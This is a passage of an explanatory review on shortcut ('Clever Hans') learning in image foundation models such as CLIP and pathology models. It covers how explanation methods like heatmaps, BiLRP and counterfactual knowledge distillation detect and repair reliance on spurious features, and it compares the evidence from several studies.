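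In CLIP, they removed the feature maps in an early layer that responded most strongly to text. Each feature map records where in the image one learned pattern appears. Removing five maps raised accuracy on trucks with the logo from 80.5 to 85.0 per cent, and removing ten gave 85.0 per cent whether or not the logo was present. Removing twenty lowered both figures to 81.2 per cent.

For the anomaly detectors, the researchers blurred every picture, both in training and in use. With the blur, D2Neighbors scored 0.93 and PatchCore 0.96 after the resizing method changed. PatchCore's score on the original pictures also rose, from 0.92 to 0.97. The blur removes much the same fine detail as the new resizing method, so these results are weak evidence of how the detectors would handle other changes, such as different lighting.

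The team reports no repair for PubMedCLIP or for the fish task. Pruning may not suit the fish task, because the unsupervised models responded too little to the fish, and removing their response to people would not make them respond more to the fish.

A repair to the base model can also harm tasks that need the removed feature. Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, trained BLIP, another model that links images and language, on three million image–caption pairs. When they used only images without text, its score on a captioning benchmark that requires reading fell from 53.7 to 41.5, while its score on ordinary photographs rose slightly. Similarly, someone searching for a brand needs the logo that is a spurious feature for sorting trucks. Kauffmann and colleagues report the repaired CLIP's accuracy only on the truck task.

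### Does the learning method matter more than the data?

According to Kauffmann and colleagues, these flaws "arise less from the data and more from inductive biases", meaning preferences built into a model and its training method. Their reason is that different training methods produced different flaws. CLIP is trained to match pictures with captions, so it benefits from reading text and recognising faces. SimCLR and Barlow Twins are trained to match crops of the same picture, and a person in the middle appears in many of the crops.

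For CLIP, the comparison cannot separate the effect of the method from that of the data, because CLIP learned from 400 million captioned images that the other two models did not use. Lin and colleagues examined LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned images, and found text in more than half the images. About 30 per cent of caption words also appeared in the picture. When they trained CLIP models with the same settings on different data, the models trained only on images with text became better at reading than those trained on a random sample or on images without text. Lin and colleagues also blame CLIP's training objective, which rewards any feature that links a picture to its caption. That objective rewards reading when captions repeat the printed words, so CLIP's reliance on text depends on both the method and the data.

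Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) similarly found, in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, that the diversity of the training images explained almost all of CLIP's advantage on sketches, unusual viewpoints and similar changes. When they trained models on the same ImageNet pictures, using either class labels or the original captions, the captions did not make the models more robust. They did not study logos, so this does not refute the claim about Clever Hans strategies, but it shows that inferring causes by comparing finished models can be misleading.

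The claim has better support for anomaly detectors, where the group had made it before. Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, compared three kinds of detector on the same product categories and found that each went wrong in its own way. For one kind, kernel density estimation, they traced the flaw to the mathematics. This detector also uses a soft minimum of squared distances to normal examples. With as many dimensions as a photograph has pixels, those distances become nearly equal, and the soft minimum behaves like an average:

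o(x) ≈ ‖x − x̄‖² + constant

where x̄ is the average normal picture. Every departure from the average then adds to the anomaly score, including the ordinary grain of a piece of wood. Adding more normal pictures would not solve this problem.

The 2020 preprint also measured the extent to which detectors were right for the wrong reasons. Its "Clever Hans score" is detection accuracy minus the agreement between the heatmap and the true defect, both out of 100. On toothbrushes, a detector built on a pretrained network had a detection accuracy of 96.4 and a Clever Hans score of 76.0, so the agreement was only 20.4. Averaging the three detectors reduced the mismatch, but the pretrained detector alone had higher detection accuracy than the combination.

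The 2020 preprint had already concluded that Clever Hans effects occur in unsupervised learning, which qualifies the 2024 preprint's claim to show this "for the first time". The published abstract of the later study leaves out that phrase. The study's new contribution was to trace the effect through foundation models into downstream classifiers.

### Could accuracy by subgroup have found the same flaws?

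Kauffmann and colleagues confirmed each failure by measuring accuracy after splitting the X-rays by source, adding logos to trucks and changing the resizing method. Those tests alone would have revealed the failures without an explanation method. The researchers reply that splitting the X-rays requires a record of where each one came from, whereas BiLRP requires neither that record nor a downstream task.

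The reply is fair, since a hospital that received the merged X-rays without their sources could not have calculated the 40 per cent figure. But BiLRP requires a person to choose pairs of images and recognise that printed letters are not a symptom. The letters are also visible on the X-rays without BiLRP, and the study does not compare reviewers who had explanations with reviewers who only looked at the images.

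Explanations seem more useful for the factory detectors. Few people would think to test whether a detector performs worse when image quality improves, but the frequency analysis gave the researchers a specific reason to try it.

### Newer foundation models in pathology

The CLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins models in these experiments all use ResNet-50, an older network design. Researchers have since found related problems in newer foundation models for pathology, which learn from microscope images of tissue. They found these problems mainly from records of which hospital each image came from.

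Hospitals cut, stain and scan tissue in slightly different ways. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten models and found that all of them strongly encoded which hospital an image came from. When classifiers built on these models misclassified one cancer type as another, they traced the errors to images of other types from the same hospital.

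Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, extended the test to 20 models, using images of 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres. The team included Müller, Dippel and Ruff, but not Montavon. All 20 models showed deficits. The researchers could identify the hospital from the models' representations with 88 to 98 per cent accuracy, BIFOLD reported when *Nature Communications* published the study in June 2026. This information does harm only if a downstream model relies on it. One such model labelled a clearly malignant piece of tissue as normal because the image came from a hospital it associated with healthy tissue.

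These results also suggest that training data affect robustness. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), which summarises the study by Kömen and colleagues, reports a correlation of 0.692 between the amount of training data and robustness. According to BIFOLD, larger models trained on more diverse data did best, along with models that also learned from text reports. Because model size and data diversity increased together, it is unclear which helped.

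Chest X-ray models remain vulnerable too. *RoentMod* describes a tool that adds signs of a chosen disease to a healthy X-ray. When its developers used it to test existing models, including foundation models, adding one disease often raised the predicted probability of others. They interpret this as a sign that the models rely on shortcuts.

*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of soft-tissue tumours, however, found that several pathology foundation models performed well despite changes in stain and scanner, particularly when the training data included a few slides with varied staining. Kömen and colleagues found that correcting the images or representations afterwards considerably reduced the risk of hospital-related errors but did not eliminate it.

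*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports repairing the base models themselves, as Kauffmann and colleagues had recommended. Further training raised the average robustness index, which measures how far biological features outweigh the hospital's signature, by 0.048 to 0.366 for every model tested. This brought the models towards about 0.9, with little loss of the information needed to tell tissue classes apart.

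## What can be done when a heatmap does not show the flaw?

The user with the untagged horse pictures approved a flawed model because its heatmaps looked right. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted flaws to test whether explanations fail in this way more generally.

They trained models to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. In some training sets, they gave one class a spurious feature: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They then added the feature to pictures that the model had placed in other classes. If the model switched to the marked class more than 85 per cent of the time, they counted it as flawed. If it switched less than 10 per cent of the time for every feature, they counted it as normal.

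On bone-age pictures with the tag, the team compared each model's heatmaps with an ideal map that marked only the tag, using an index of visual similarity that gives 1 for identical images. The flawed model's heatmaps scored 0.65 to 0.81, so a person who already suspected the tag could have confirmed it. But the normal model's heatmaps scored 0.46 to 0.61, which means they often highlighted a tag that the model ignored. No heatmap method reliably revealed the blur, even on blurred pictures.

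On pictures without the tag, the heatmaps of the flawed and normal models had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for three methods and 0.75 for a fourth. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that such heatmaps would not alert a user. The scores only weakly support this, because the team's scale counts 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, so three of the methods produced different heatmaps for the two models.

Their study of 200 people is more direct evidence. About half had trained a machine learning model before. The participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, and the researchers warned only some of them about possible spurious features. The study covered heatmaps, TCAV (which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user names), and a method that ranks training pictures by their influence on a prediction.

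| Median rating | Normal model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| No explanation | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only TCAV led participants to reject the flawed model, and only when they had been given a warning. Heatmaps still made participants somewhat more cautious about the flawed model, lowering its median rating by a point without lowering that of the normal model.

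A later test suggests that heatmaps contain more information than people can see in them. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, trained 100 flawed and 100 sound models on pictures of simple shapes. They then trained a separate classifier to tell from one explanation whether the model behind it was flawed. The classifier was right 72 to 83 per cent of the time on heatmaps from models it had not seen, depending on the spurious feature, and 84 to 90 per cent of the time when the pictures belonged to the affected class but lacked the feature. However, it had learned from many heatmaps of models already known to be flawed or sound, which a user with a single suspect model does not have.

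Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the earlier similarity scores. They made artificial heatmaps and found that, for pictures without the feature, the score was nearly the same for ideal heatmaps (0.991) and pure noise (0.996).

Neither result is conclusive for Montavon's own tools. Adebayo and colleagues tested four gradient-based heatmap methods but not LRP, and they did not cluster heatmaps as SpRAy does.

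### Separating the parts of an explanation

Montavon and his colleagues concede that heatmaps have limits, including the mixing of valid and invalid features that he described in his lecture. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues, 2022), which he co-wrote, addresses this by splitting one heatmap into several. Like the frequency analysis of the factory detectors, the method uses a virtual layer, which here sorts a layer's activations into groups of directions. If a is the list of activations, c describes how strongly the output responds to each of them, and Uₖ holds the directions of group k, that group's share of the prediction is Rₖ = (Uₖᵀa)ᵀ(Uₖᵀc). The method chooses directions that make these shares large, so they capture what the model uses, whereas the directions in ordinary PCA capture whatever varies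 most. For a network that recognised basketball pictures, the method produced separate heatmaps for the court, the outfits, the faces and the ball. A user could then reject the faces and keep the ball, and the team demonstrates the removal of Clever Hans strategies as one use.

The concept-dictionary experiment by Schnake and colleagues, including Montavon, shows how mixing can hinder a repair. They put a mark on every training picture of the digit 6 and supplied a mask showing where it was. For each explanation method, they removed the parts of the pictures whose relevance overlapped most with the mask, then retrained the model. Results were best after removing 1.0 to 5.8 per cent of the patterns with their method, and 5.7 to 9.6 per cent of the pixels with LRP. When the mark was a horizontal stripe, the model retrained after LRP still relied partly on it. Removing pixels also left grey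 areas with sharp edges, which may have contributed to the problem. Because the mask showed where the mark was, the experiment does not test whether anyone would have found the mark without it.

### A flaw that has no location

Splitting a heatmap does not help if the flaw has no location. Bender and colleagues write that such methods can miss a model's sensitivity to size, position or colour, and cannot highlight a feature that is absent. A heatmap divides the prediction among pixels, and an object's size belongs to no particular pixel. If one model judges a cell by its size and another by its structure, both their heatmaps might highlight the cell's outline.

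The team encountered this problem while working with the chemical company BASF. To test whether chemicals harm the ovaries of rats' female offspring, pathologists count follicles, the structures that contain egg cells. A primordial follicle has a single ring of granulosa cells around the egg cell, and a growing follicle has additional layers. Growing follicles are usually larger too, but size does not define them.

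Bender, Anders and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation*, started with a network that detected and classified follicles with high test accuracy. LRP heatmaps did not show it using the cell layers, which was a useful warning, but they also did not show what it used instead. The researchers then generated counterfactuals, versions of a picture changed just enough to change a model's answer, and these pointed to size. The counterfactuals explained a new classifier, trained on pictures with the surroundings blacked out, so they are not strictly comparable with the heatmaps.

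### Correcting the model with altered pictures

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) uses such pictures to repair the model as well:

1. A generator alters a training picture until the model changes its answer.
2. A teacher, ideally a human expert, compares the two pictures and decides whether the feature that defines the class has really changed.
3. If it has, the altered picture gets the new class label. If it has not, the picture keeps its original label.
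4. The developer adds the altered pictures to the training data and retrains the model.

The generator must produce changes that people can see. If it adjusted pixels freely, it could often change the classifier's prediction with faint noise that reveals nothing about the classifier's strategy. The 2025 version's method, SCE, therefore uses a diffusion model, a network trained to generate realistic pictures. It also uses a smoothed copy of the classifier to guide its changes, limits each counterfactual to few changes, and blocks changes it has already used so that the next counterfactual shows something else.

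Descriptions of CFKD differ on whether the pictures that the teacher accepts in step 3 are added to the training data. They are added in the 2023 version and in the text of the 2025 paper, but the 2025 paper's pseudocode adds only the rejected pictures. Ole Delzer and Sidney Bender also added only rejected pictures in their *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, reasoning that accepted ones mostly enlarge groups that are already large.

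The follicle data show why rejected pictures help. Of 1,507 follicles, 776 are small and primordial, 459 large and growing, 155 large and primordial, and 117 small and growing. A model that calls every large follicle "growing" and every small one "primordial" is right on 1,235 of them, or 82 per cent. When the generator tries to turn a small primordial follicle into a growing one, this model changes its answer once the follicle is large enough, even if the follicle still has one ring of cells. The teacher rejects the change, and the picture joins the training data as a large primordial follicle.

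If every follicle from the two big groups yields one such picture, the data contain 931 large primordial and 576 small growing follicles. The size rule is then right on only 1,235 of 2,742 pictures, or 45 per cent, so retraining penalises a rule that the original training rewarded.

CFKD uses "feedback accuracy", the share of counterfactuals from validation pictures that the teacher accepts, to determine when to stop. If the teacher judges well, a rising share means that the model increasingly changes its answer for the right reasons. Unlike ordinary validation accuracy, feedback accuracy does not reward a model for relying on a correlation found in both the training and validation data.

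### Results on five tasks

Bender and colleagues tested CFKD on five tasks. In Square, the model judges the brightness of a small square, but the background brightness correlates with the answer. In Smiling, the opacity of a copyright tag correlates with the smile. In Blond, few of the blond people are men. Camelyon17 consists of tissue images, some with cancer, in which the hospital correlates with the diagnosis. The fifth is the follicle task. For the first four, the researchers used 1,000 pictures and made the correlation very strong.

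They measured average group accuracy by splitting each class into pictures with and without the spurious feature, then averaging the accuracy over the four resulting groups. A model that relied only on the spurious feature would score 50%, because it would be right on two groups and wrong on the other two.

| Task | Original model | Best rival | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 51.1 | 78.6 | 94.5 |
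| Smiling | 51.3 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond | 72.7 | 77.5 | 79.1 |
| Camelyon17 | 55.3 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Follicles | 65.9 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

The best competing method on Blond was deep feature reweighting (DFR), which retrains the last layer on equal numbers of pictures from each group. On the other tasks, the best was RR-ClArC, which penalises the network for responding to the spurious feature, although a related method, P-ClArC, did equally well on Square.

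CFKD also worked on Square and Smiling when the correlation in the training data was perfect. DFR and RR-ClArC cannot run in that situation because they need examples that break the correlation.

The gain was smaller with UNI, a foundation model for pathology. With a linear classifier on UNI's representation, CFKD raised accuracy on Camelyon17 from 70.6 to 75.2, compared with 73.6 for DFR. The small network that the team had trained from scratch started much lower, at 55.3, but finished higher, at 78.7.

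### How much depends on the teacher and the generator

In most runs the teacher was an "oracle", a second network trained on data without the artificial correlation. This makes experiments repeatable, but real users lack such data, and the 2023 paper points out that anyone who had it should simply train the model on it. The scores therefore measure how well CFKD works with a very good teacher.

The researchers gave the competing methods perfect group labels, which CFKD did not need. But CFKD's oracle was trained on data that separated the real feature from the spurious one. Both sides had information that a user would struggle to get, and the comparison does not show whose performance would drop more without it.

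A human teacher was tested only on the Square task, with a weaker correlation, and improved the model. Judging whether a small square has become brighter takes no expertise, so the result is weak evidence of how well pathologists would judge altered tissue. A teacher that accepted or rejected pictures at random reduced the model's accuracy to chance. Separately, the team altered training pictures with the same diffusion model but without a teacher, and accuracy did not change on Blond, Camelyon17 or Follicles. Both results indicate that the gains depend on the teacher's judgement and not only on the extra pictures.

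The generator matters just as much. The researchers tested four generators on Square, Smiling and Camelyon17, and only SCE, which Bender also helped to develop, improved the model on all three. ACE nearly matched SCE on Smiling (79.4 against 79.6) but did not improve the model on the other two tasks. On Camelyon17, two of the alternatives made the model worse.

The team left EGEM out of the comparison. Including it would have been informative because EGEM needs neither group labels nor a teacher to judge altered pictures.

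### A second comparison by two of the same authors

Delzer and Bender's April 2026 study compared CFKD with four competing methods, again with few pictures and strong correlations. Both had also written the 2025 CFKD paper, so the comparison is not independent. The study used the same five tasks, four of them in two versions, which made nine settings. Except for the follicles, each setting had 800 training and 200 validation pictures, and the smallest groups had eight pictures for training and two for validation.

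CFKD had the highest average group accuracy in six of the nine settings and came second in two. Its scores in the five settings that match the 2025 paper are identical to the decimal, so they add no new evidence about CFKD itself. Some of the other scores changed. On the follicles, the original model's score rose from 65.9 to 72.5 and DFR's from 73.3 to 82.7, which cut CFKD's lead over the best other method from 4.1 points to 1.2. That difference is too small to rank the two methods with only about 150 test pictures. DFR was also at a disadvantage in other settings. Delzer and Bender acknowledge that it should have had separate data for retraining, but they gave it only 32 pictures that the model had already been trained on.

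The study is also a demanding test of SpRAy, which the competing methods would need in practice to obtain their group labels. SpRAy gave almost perfect labels for Square, but no usable labels in four of the nine settings, including both versions of Blond. In one version of Smiling, only a fifth of the 30 pictures it assigned to a small group belonged there. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so the researchers drew most clusters by hand, knowing which feature they were looking for. A user who did not know the feature would probably do worse.

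SpRAy did find other features, however, grouping some tissue images by a black bar across the picture and some portraits by background colour. The bar appeared in only one class, so it may have been a second, unplanned spurious feature.

A repair based on poor labels could make the model worse. On the follicles, RR-ClArC scored 68.8 with SpRAy's labels and 79.8 with the true labels, while the uncorrected model scored 72.5. Choosing among repaired models was also unreliable, because the measured accuracy for a group with two validation pictures can only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent. CFKD avoids this problem by using feedback accuracy, but it took the most computing time of the methods tested.

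CFKD failed in one setting, a version of Camelyon17 in which each hospital's images all had the same diagnosis. With CFKD, average group accuracy stayed at 75.4 and accuracy on the worst group fell from 42.1 to 36.2. DFR reached an average of 81.8. Delzer and Bender examined the altered tissue images and could not find the cause. The images seemed realistic, but the two lacked a pathologist's training and could not tell whether the generator had changed the signs of cancer or whether the oracle had judged the changes correctly.
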